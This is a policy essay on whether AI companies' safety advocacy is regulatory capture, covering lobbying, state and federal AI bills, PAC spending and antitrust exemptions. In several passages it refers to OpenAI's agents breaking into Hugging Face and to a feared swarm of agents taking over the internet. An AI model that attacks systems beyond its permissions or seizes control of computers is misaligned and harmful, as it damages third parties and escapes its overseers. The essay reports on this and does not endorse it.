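Market liberals such as Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen want few laws aimed specifically at AI. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) gives a detailed version of their argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that when a technology law is badly designed, a few large firms gain a lot and everyone else loses a little, so the large firms have much more reason to organise and influence the law. Regulators also have to guess how the technology will develop, and they find it hard to correct a rule once they have made it. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law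 of contracts, fraud and compensation for injury, which courts can apply to new technologies as cases arise. This approach is attractive when a harm is limited and a court can order somebody to pay for it, but it is much less useful against irreversible harm.

Advocates of openness, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and the software organisation Mozilla, mainly want to protect developers' freedom to publish models. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that influential people in American AI have tried to "paint open models in a very bad light". Tom's Hardware points out that models from American labs misbehave too, citing incidents at OpenAI.

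Critics of corporate power want stronger regulation and less industry influence over it. The AI Now Institute joined labour, consumer and environmental groups in a "People's AI Action Plan", a response to a White House plan that they said Big Tech interests had written. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes an explicitly anti-capitalist policy, with redistribution and democratic control of technological infrastructure. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute proposes more conventional remedies, such as competition rules and requirements that let customers move between AI companies' products.

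The first and third camps disagree about what capture looks like. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways firms influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were influencing public discussion and evading or contentiously interpreting existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is close to what Sacks and Dickinson say against AI laws. Market liberals think capture is likely to happen through new AI laws, while Birhane and colleagues think it usually happens when somebody weakens or ignores a law.

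Birhane and colleagues say that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted with industry's participation, became weaker at each stage, until its protections for human rights were optional. They regard that as capture, but a market liberal might regard the weaker code as a small improvement.

Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture there is, and 75 of their articles came from one news agency, Reuters. So their count can't show that weakened rules are a bigger problem than rules that keep rivals out. But it is a reminder that AI firms often campaign against regulation. Birhane and colleagues mention a political fund through which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg plan to promote "industry-friendly policies".

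Critics of corporate power also doubt that open models would do much to disperse power. Birhane and colleagues quote Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, who wrote in 2021 that the big companies control the tools and software of AI research, so that "they make the water in which AI research swims". Someone who downloads a model for free may still have to rent computers from one of those companies to run it. Amodei, on the other side of the debate, similarly says that open models only partly address the concentration of power, since training and running them takes so much computing.

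Advocates of openness can reply that a partial remedy is better than none. A customer who can run a good free model has a reason not to pay a high price for a closed one, even if the free model runs on Amazon's computers. But the critics of corporate power are right that freedom to publish a model doesn't give anyone a data centre. They want governments to intervene in who owns and controls that infrastructure, which market liberals would oppose. So a lawmaker who accepts that AI firms are capturing regulation still doesn't know whether to repeal rules, protect open models or regulate the firms more heavily.

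### From a "regulatory frenzy" to a "cartel"

Sacks has attacked Anthropic on this point since at least October 2025. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, he said Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Albergotti also quotes a critic from the opposite side, the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company hypocritical. In Shapira's view, a company that warns about AI and builds it anyway makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

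The argument resurfaced in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed the claim directly.

According to Kahn, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with little revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

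This is a good answer for small startups, but it is less reassuring for the developer of an open-weight model nearly as capable as Anthropic's, because the exemptions wouldn't cover it. A rule about the model's "particular risks" could also be anything from a safety test to a ban.

Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres. Anthropic needs data centres too. The two complaints could both be true, since public hostility might hurt every AI company slightly but lead to rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals much more. But the harm to Anthropic is a reason to doubt that the warnings are only a commercial tactic.

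In September, after Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or fix prices, which American antitrust law generally forbids. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson repeated the charge in a Townhall column, where he thought the strongest evidence for it was Amodei's statement in his essay that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. Von Thun, whose politics are very different from Sacks's or Erickson's, also warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

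A more innocent reason to involve the government is antitrust law. Ball notes that frontier developers could work more efficiently if they shared research on safety and security, but that doing so directly might break the law. An exemption that let them exchange methods for detecting cheating agents would do customers little harm. An agreement about how fast to develop new models is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent, because customers would wait longer for better products. Amodei wants the companies to coordinate on pace, so an exemption for sharing research wouldn't be enough for his plan.

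It is less clear that such a cartel would be profitable. Mozilla estimated in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the leaders alone paused for six months, their competitors might catch up, unless those competitors' progress depends on copying the leaders. A pause makes commercial sense for the leaders mainly if the law also slows their competitors. Export controls and limits on open-weight models are therefore better places to look for regulatory capture than the pause is.

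Loke called the timing of the requests to slow down "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting the American firms on price. She also thinks the firms are genuinely worried about safety.

The companies' plans to go public added to the suspicion. Erickson wrote that Anthropic had lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025, and that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. Meta, which publishes open models, made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. Erickson concluded that rules to keep out rivals were the cheapest advantage available to firms that had never made an annual profit. Investors will pay more for shares in a company with a protected position, but alarming the public could also lower the share price. Erickson himself cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI as a risk in its filing. Anthropic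 was not short of customers either. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025.

Erickson disclosed at the end of the column that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written nearly all of it and had concluded that there was a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's opinion isn't inside information about Anthropic's plans.

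### Whether METR is independent

Amodei wants outside evaluators to have desks, access badges and laptops at the AI companies, and he named METR as an example. Sacks says METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. If he is right, and a law required such evaluations, a friendly evaluator could be lenient with Anthropic and strict with its competitors.

Erickson tries to support this by pointing to funding from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two investors in Anthropic who he says also fund the AI safety movement. But the specific links he describes are to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, and to groups whose leaders publicised the resignation. He gives no figures for METR's funding and cites no finding by METR that favoured Anthropic. Shared donors and former colleagues are a good reason to demand disclosure,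 but they aren't proof that anybody changed a result.

METR's record so far doesn't settle the matter. Its researchers' findings about the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence against the idea that METR protects AI companies in general. But the findings don't count against Sacks's charge, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. An equally embarrassing report about Anthropic would be much more relevant.

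An evaluator with no connection to Anthropic's investors would still need the companies' permission for access, so it would have the same reason as METR to worry about writing a harsh report. A law could remove this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access and having the government choose them instead of the company.

Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who opted in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. With several bodies, no single group of friends could control the market. Developers would probably prefer the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The protection from lawsuits could also be very valuable to a large firm. Erickson points out that audits cost a large company little, while liability grows with what its products do,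 and he complains that Amodei's essay didn't mention product liability.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a warning

Even if everyone who runs Anthropic cared only about money, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, and a future system that pursued the wrong goal would be just as dangerous.

The warnings are also older than the firms. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem of keeping an "ultraintelligent" machine under control. OpenAI's founders were worried about it in 2015, when they had no product to protect.

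Many people who warn about AI would gain nothing from protecting Anthropic against competition, and some would like to close the company down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody should build superintelligence. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, told Shapira that Anthropic is well placed to work on the problem but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. The leading firms would lose the most if governments took this advice.

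The accusers also have financial interests. Sacks and Baker are both investors, and companies that sell chips or publish open models do better if governments leave them alone. Most of the arguments on both sides come from people with a financial interest, which is not enough to refute them.

*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead recommends weighing each person's record, being more willing to believe people who generally behave in a principled way and more suspicious of those who use underhand tactics such as personal attacks. This is sensible advice for judging sincerity, although most people find it easier to see principled behaviour in their own side.

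All this supports the warnings much better than it supports any particular law. The Baptists already objected to drink, so bootleggers only had to support a version of the law that suited them. Similarly, AI firms could use a danger that independent researchers were right to worry about to push for the clauses that most hurt their competitors.

### How to tell capture from benefit

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture much too readily. They define capture as an industry repeatedly steering regulation, by its own intent and action, away from the public interest and towards its own. A benefit to the industry isn't enough to show capture, because it could be a coincidence, a mistake, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

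Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from who gained by it. But as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against reading too much into a revealing document. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission could be "of great use to the railroads", Olney wrote, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected. An AI executive's email looking forward to a licensing law's effect on startups would be weak evidence for the same reason.

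They say that anyone claiming capture should show three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

For the first, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims of laws a legislature has passed and asking whether regulators have departed from them. That won't work for most of the AI dispute in Washington, which is still about which laws to pass, though one can compare drafts.

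Imagine a bill requires every developer of a powerful model to have it tested. After meetings with a company that sells only closed models, the bill's sponsors add a duty to monitor all users, which open-weight developers can't meet. Government scientists advise that another measure would reduce the danger just as much, and the company lobbies against it. The company's staff write in internal emails that the aim is to get rid of a competitor. That would be much stronger evidence of capture than Anthropic supporting a testing law it could easily afford to comply with.

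By this standard, the accusations against Anthropic are plausible but unproven. Its critics have shown that it asks for rules and might profit from them, but they haven't shown that it shifted a rule away from the public interest in order to profit. The accusation about the European code meets more of the standard because it describes an actual change of policy, but it too needs evidence about who caused the change and why.

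Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard is demanding and may miss some real cases. It suits scholars better than legislators, who have to vote before evidence such as emails is available. A legislator who suspects that a clause protects leading firms can more simply ask whether another clause would protect the public equally well while excluding fewer competitors.

Even proof of capture wouldn't always justify abandoning a law. Suppose a well-designed safety law would be worth 100 to the public, and lobbying reduces this to 60. Carpenter and Moss call that weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no law. If lobbying reduced the value to minus 20, it would be strong capture, and the public would be better off with no law or a completely new one. In the same book, Moss and Carpenter conclude that most regulation is probably weakly captured, and they suspect strong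 capture is far less common.

The difference depends on what the law does for the public, not on why lawmakers passed it. Lawmakers could write a law entirely to please Anthropic and still leave the public safer than with no law.

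## What AI firms have asked of lawmakers, and what the laws require

If the leading AI firms talked about safety in order to capture regulation, we would expect them to have asked lawmakers for rules that burden rivals more than themselves. Since 2023 they have sometimes done this, but more often they have asked for weaker rules than lawmakers proposed, or for none. They have also disagreed with one another too much for "the industry" to be treated as having a single position.

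### A licence in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 is probably the best early evidence for the charge that safety talk protects incumbent firms. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. Altman said the burden should fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, not on startups or open-source projects. But a startup that caught up with OpenAI would have needed a licence just as it became a competitor.

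In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI sought lighter regulation. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (June 2023) reported this from documents obtained from the European Commission. The European Union was then writing its AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In 2022 OpenAI had sent officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't classify all such systems as high-risk, and gave their developers separate, lighter duties.

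OpenAI could consistently want strict rules for very powerful systems that nobody had built yet and light rules for the products it was selling. Someone who sincerely feared superintelligence might want this, and so might a company that cared only about revenue. But the European lobbying doesn't look like an attempt to keep rivals out, since lighter duties for general-purpose systems would help every company that made one.

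OpenAI didn't keep asking for the licence either. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar change in government. Safety was a priority for many policymakers in 2023, but the federal government later opposed states that tried to regulate frontier AI. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to protect itself from competitors, it should have wanted it more in 2025, when it had many more of them.

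### How the firms responded to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first major American bill to propose binding rules for frontier developers. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3's. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

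Almost no startup could have spent enough to be covered by the rule. Most of the largest firms opposed it, although they should have supported it if safety rules benefit them.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was particularly worried about open-weight models, because a developer might be liable for what other people did with a model after downloading and changing it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups. Most startups would have been exempt, but many build their products on free models from companies like Meta and would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing its models.

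Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed rules before one, and it wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency. Wiener made many of these changes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, also supported the bill.

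Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a law for the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

The episode is fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the capture theory, in which big AI firms welcome safety rules because small ones can't afford them. It doesn't rule out a more careful version, in which a large company wants protection from competitors but opposes a particular bill because the risk of lawsuits outweighs that benefit. Anthropic's eventual support is also hard to interpret, because the changes it requested made the bill weaker for every developer, including itself.

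### What the laws require

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which left out the shutdown and audit requirements. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they already followed the European code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to closely resemble SB 53. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The table compares these with the European law, taking the FRONTIER Act's July thresholds from the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

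| Law or bill | Computing threshold | Further threshold for heavier duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with a state office |
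| EU AI Act | None for basic duties; 10²⁵ operations for a presumption of "systemic risk" | No revenue threshold | Document every general-purpose model; also test the riskiest ones, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion spent developing AI over three years | Publish reports and report incidents; larger firms also need yearly independent audits |

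A company that has never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under either state law, however dangerous its model is. A startup with little revenue that crosses this threshold has to report serious incidents and publish some information about its models, but it doesn't have to produce the full safety framework. New York also exempts universities doing academic research.

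Because of these thresholds, the state laws do little to keep out newcomers. They also require little of the leading firms. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for a company with yearly revenue in the tens of billions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even a requirement to publish a safety plan is easy to satisfy on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

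The European law is more likely to burden a small firm, because its threshold for the riskiest models is a tenth of the American one and a company with no revenue can cross it. Its duties are also among the heaviest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

None of the three enacted laws bans open-weight models. California and New York don't exempt these models, but their developers can publish a safety plan and report incidents as other developers do. Neither state requires developers to monitor everyone who downloads a model or to withdraw copies. The EU excuses free open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Developers of open models that powerful have the same duties as developers of equally powerful closed models, though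 they have less control over a model after releasing it.

A federal shutdown duty could be more of a problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would make developers maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), these could include cutting off users' access. If Congress applied the duty to downloaded copies, which nobody can switch off remotely, it would exclude open-weight developers, whatever the bill's sponsors intended.

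### The campaign to override state laws

Congress could stop states from regulating AI by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting any federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

OpenAI had already asked the White House that March to relieve developers of the growing number of state rules and let companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government instead. In the same document, it called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and urged restrictions on Chinese models. These requests come much closer to what the capture theory predicts, because OpenAI wanted fewer rules for itself and more for a competitor whose models were cheap and open.

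In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress, by signing an executive order under which states could lose federal funds over them. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that again called for uniform national rules. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of Democratic senators responded with a bill to repeal the order.

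Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws. According to ArcaMax, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them, for three years. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three functions. The offer of federal rules didn't satisfy everyone in the industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to an "aggressive auditing regime".

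In September 2026, senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care to prevent harm. The bill would let government auditors test the companies' products, and companies could go to court if the government blocked a model. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the bill was unlikely to pass because Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

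Dario Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 ban. In his November 2026 essay he wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed on this point, and it isn't obvious which position would favour incumbents. Opposing preemption could benefit Anthropic, because companies with large legal departments can most easily handle fifty different state laws. But the main state laws on frontier AI exempt most small firms, so Anthropic would mainly be keeping more rules for itself and its largest rivals.

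### Money in the 2026 midterms

The same disagreement divided the two main political networks funded by AI money. Hadas Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that Leading the Future wanted a federal framework instead of state regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, started Public First to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Meta created a third group, partly to fight state rules.

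The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed election records before the vote. The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
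| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future looks more successful by this count, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, including some who had barely taken a position on AI. Public First spent more money on fewer people. Its winning candidates included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written a sweeping AI law in Colorado.

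The networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and his loss angered so many OpenAI employees that Brockman, who had given $25 million earlier in the year, withdrew a planned donation of the same size. It would therefore be wrong to treat Leading the Future's aims as those of everyone at OpenAI, or even of the company.

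By the autumn, the candidates had less use for AI money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. An allied group still spent over $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning by campaigning against technology companies and data centres.

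In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Public opinion may therefore have contributed more than Anthropic's money to the wins by supporters of regulation. The Leading the Future network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

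Still, Leading the Future's donors could get much of what they wanted by preventing a safety law, while Anthropic needed Congress to pass one. A law has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a veto, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

Anthropic's donations fit sincere concern and commercial interest about equally well, since a company might pay for either, but they show that it backed its support for regulation with money. Miller and colleagues count $116 million in donations from Andreessen and Horowitz to candidates and groups over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Those donations are consistent with an attempt to avoid rules, an aim the two defended as good for startups.

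### Three weeks in September

On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, less than two months after the company linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. This was a big change from 2025, when Altman opposed government approval, but not a complete one, since OpenAI had long said it preferred national rules to state ones.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack suggested that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

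His plan had three steps:

- Frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check how the company trained models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared this with banking supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
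- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while checking that they complied.

Amodei didn't want to stop training models. He said the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He said they could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

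The first step is a burden on Anthropic and gives it no obvious advantage. Mowshowitz says, though, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The second step deserves more suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would fall behind by being careful, which is a standard argument for regulating competitors together. But a company in the lead gains more from preserving everyone's position than one that is trying to catch up. Karpf notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

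Amodei had also been asking for more over time. In January 2026 he still thought transparency laws were the right place to start, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By November he wanted the government to be able to halt development. Between those dates, Anthropic's commercial position improved, AI became more capable, and the most serious incident on record occurred, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which of these moved him.

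His November essay answers one complaint from critics, that he had said nothing about product liability. He wrote that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. A firm that only wanted convenient regulation would probably have asked for that protection.

Trump rejected the industry's calls for a slower pace, asking when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks opposed the same proposals for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the rules would entrench the firms.

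### An antitrust exemption for going slower

The second step would need competitors to agree on how fast to work, which may be illegal. On 23 July, more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to address this, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let AI companies share information about serious AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of a model to reduce such a risk, without breaking antitrust law.

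To qualify for the protection, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department, before delaying anything, which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if they failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

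The bill has weaknesses too. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not know that their suppliers had agreed to delay a product. The bill's protection for information sharing explicitly excludes price-fixing and dividing up a market, but its protection for agreements to delay has no such explicit exclusion. The companies would still have to show that safety was their purpose, and a court might well reject an agreement that served mainly to keep prices high. Lawmakers could easily extend the exclusion to agreements to delay.

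The bill couldn't make anyone else slow down, so firms would probably benefit commercially more from the part about foreign rivals. The risks it covers include distillation by certain foreign countries when it seriously threatens national security. In distillation, a developer cheaply trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against this practice. American firms could coordinate against Chinese competitors that copy their models, which might improve security and would certainly help the firms' business.

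Google endorsed the bill, as did several AI safety groups that do not sell models, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Felstead (2025) had earlier argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases could discourage companies from testing models together or sharing what they knew, even when this would clearly help.

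Others doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Antitrust experts pointed out that American authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity, though neither this allowance nor Lehane's point about safety talks covers an agreement to slow down.

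Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, raised a different concern, saying that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) shows that the administration was still hostile to the exemption request on 7 October.

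According to Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the exemption by the end of November.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

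Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The six companies had been arguing about open models and regulation for years, so the fact that they all signed suggests that it required little of any of them. It doesn't burden startups, since they can decline to sign. If a later law or government contract required companies to follow the accord, smaller firms would have more reason to worry about the cost of auditors.

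The accord is also useful to companies that would rather avoid a law, because they can say they already regulate themselves. Two months later, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### What the record fits

The 17 experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried about outcomes that included weak rules or none. The methods of influence they mentioned included agenda-setting, advocacy such as lobbying (13 experts), influence over academic research (ten) and control of information (nine). Some also thought that companies gained influence through their prestige and the media.

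Those interviews are evidence of what experts feared, but not of how often it happened. But the bills since then make the fears look reasonable. Large firms opposed SB 1047, its successor was much milder, and several of the firms supported overriding even the mild state laws. Lawmakers had other reasons for these decisions, including worry about competition with China, so the companies' lobbying may not have caused them.

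Avoidance best describes Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which have mostly opposed binding rules and profit from open models and from startups that use them. It also describes Google fairly well. Google opposed SB 1047, but it endorsed an exemption that would make cooperation easier.

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It asked for AI developers to be licensed when it had few competitors, later asked for relief from state laws, and then called for mandatory rules after its own agents had attacked another company. A desire to entrench itself explains the licensing proposal and the request for limits on Chinese models, but not its opposition to SB 1047. A preference for a single federal system, ideally one it could help design, explains more of its record. The change in September 2026 could also reflect real alarm. OpenAI's response to a specific federal bill would be better evidence than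 the announcement.

Of the AI firms, Anthropic comes closest to sincere concern. It has supported rules that bind it and exempt smaller firms, spent heavily on candidates who favour regulation, and argued against the liability protection that a self-interested firm would want. But it also weakened SB 1047 before supporting it. The suspicion that it wants to entrench itself is strongest where it asks for limits on the chips and copying methods that help its cheapest competitors, because of all its proposals these burden Anthropic least and its rivals most. The limits may still be justified.

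## Whether safety rules in other industries favoured large firms

Dickinson argues from history and economic theory that fear of new technologies repeatedly leads lawmakers to pass laws that entrench incumbents. Economists have also tried to measure this effect in industries regulated for decades. Their results are mixed, and the evidence that large firms gained seems clearest in medicines.

### New medicines after 1962

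In 1962 Congress tightened American drug law after thalidomide, taken by pregnant women, caused birth defects in Europe. Until then, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and removed the time limit.

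Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new medicines the amendments had prevented. He counted only drugs whose chemical formula nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Something else might have caused the fall, so Peltzman modelled the market as it was before the amendments. He assumed that companies each year close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want to have on the market and the number they already have:

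new drugs = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already available)

The number of new drugs companies wanted depended on recent prescription sales and spending on doctors. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated k at about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two thirds of the gap each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

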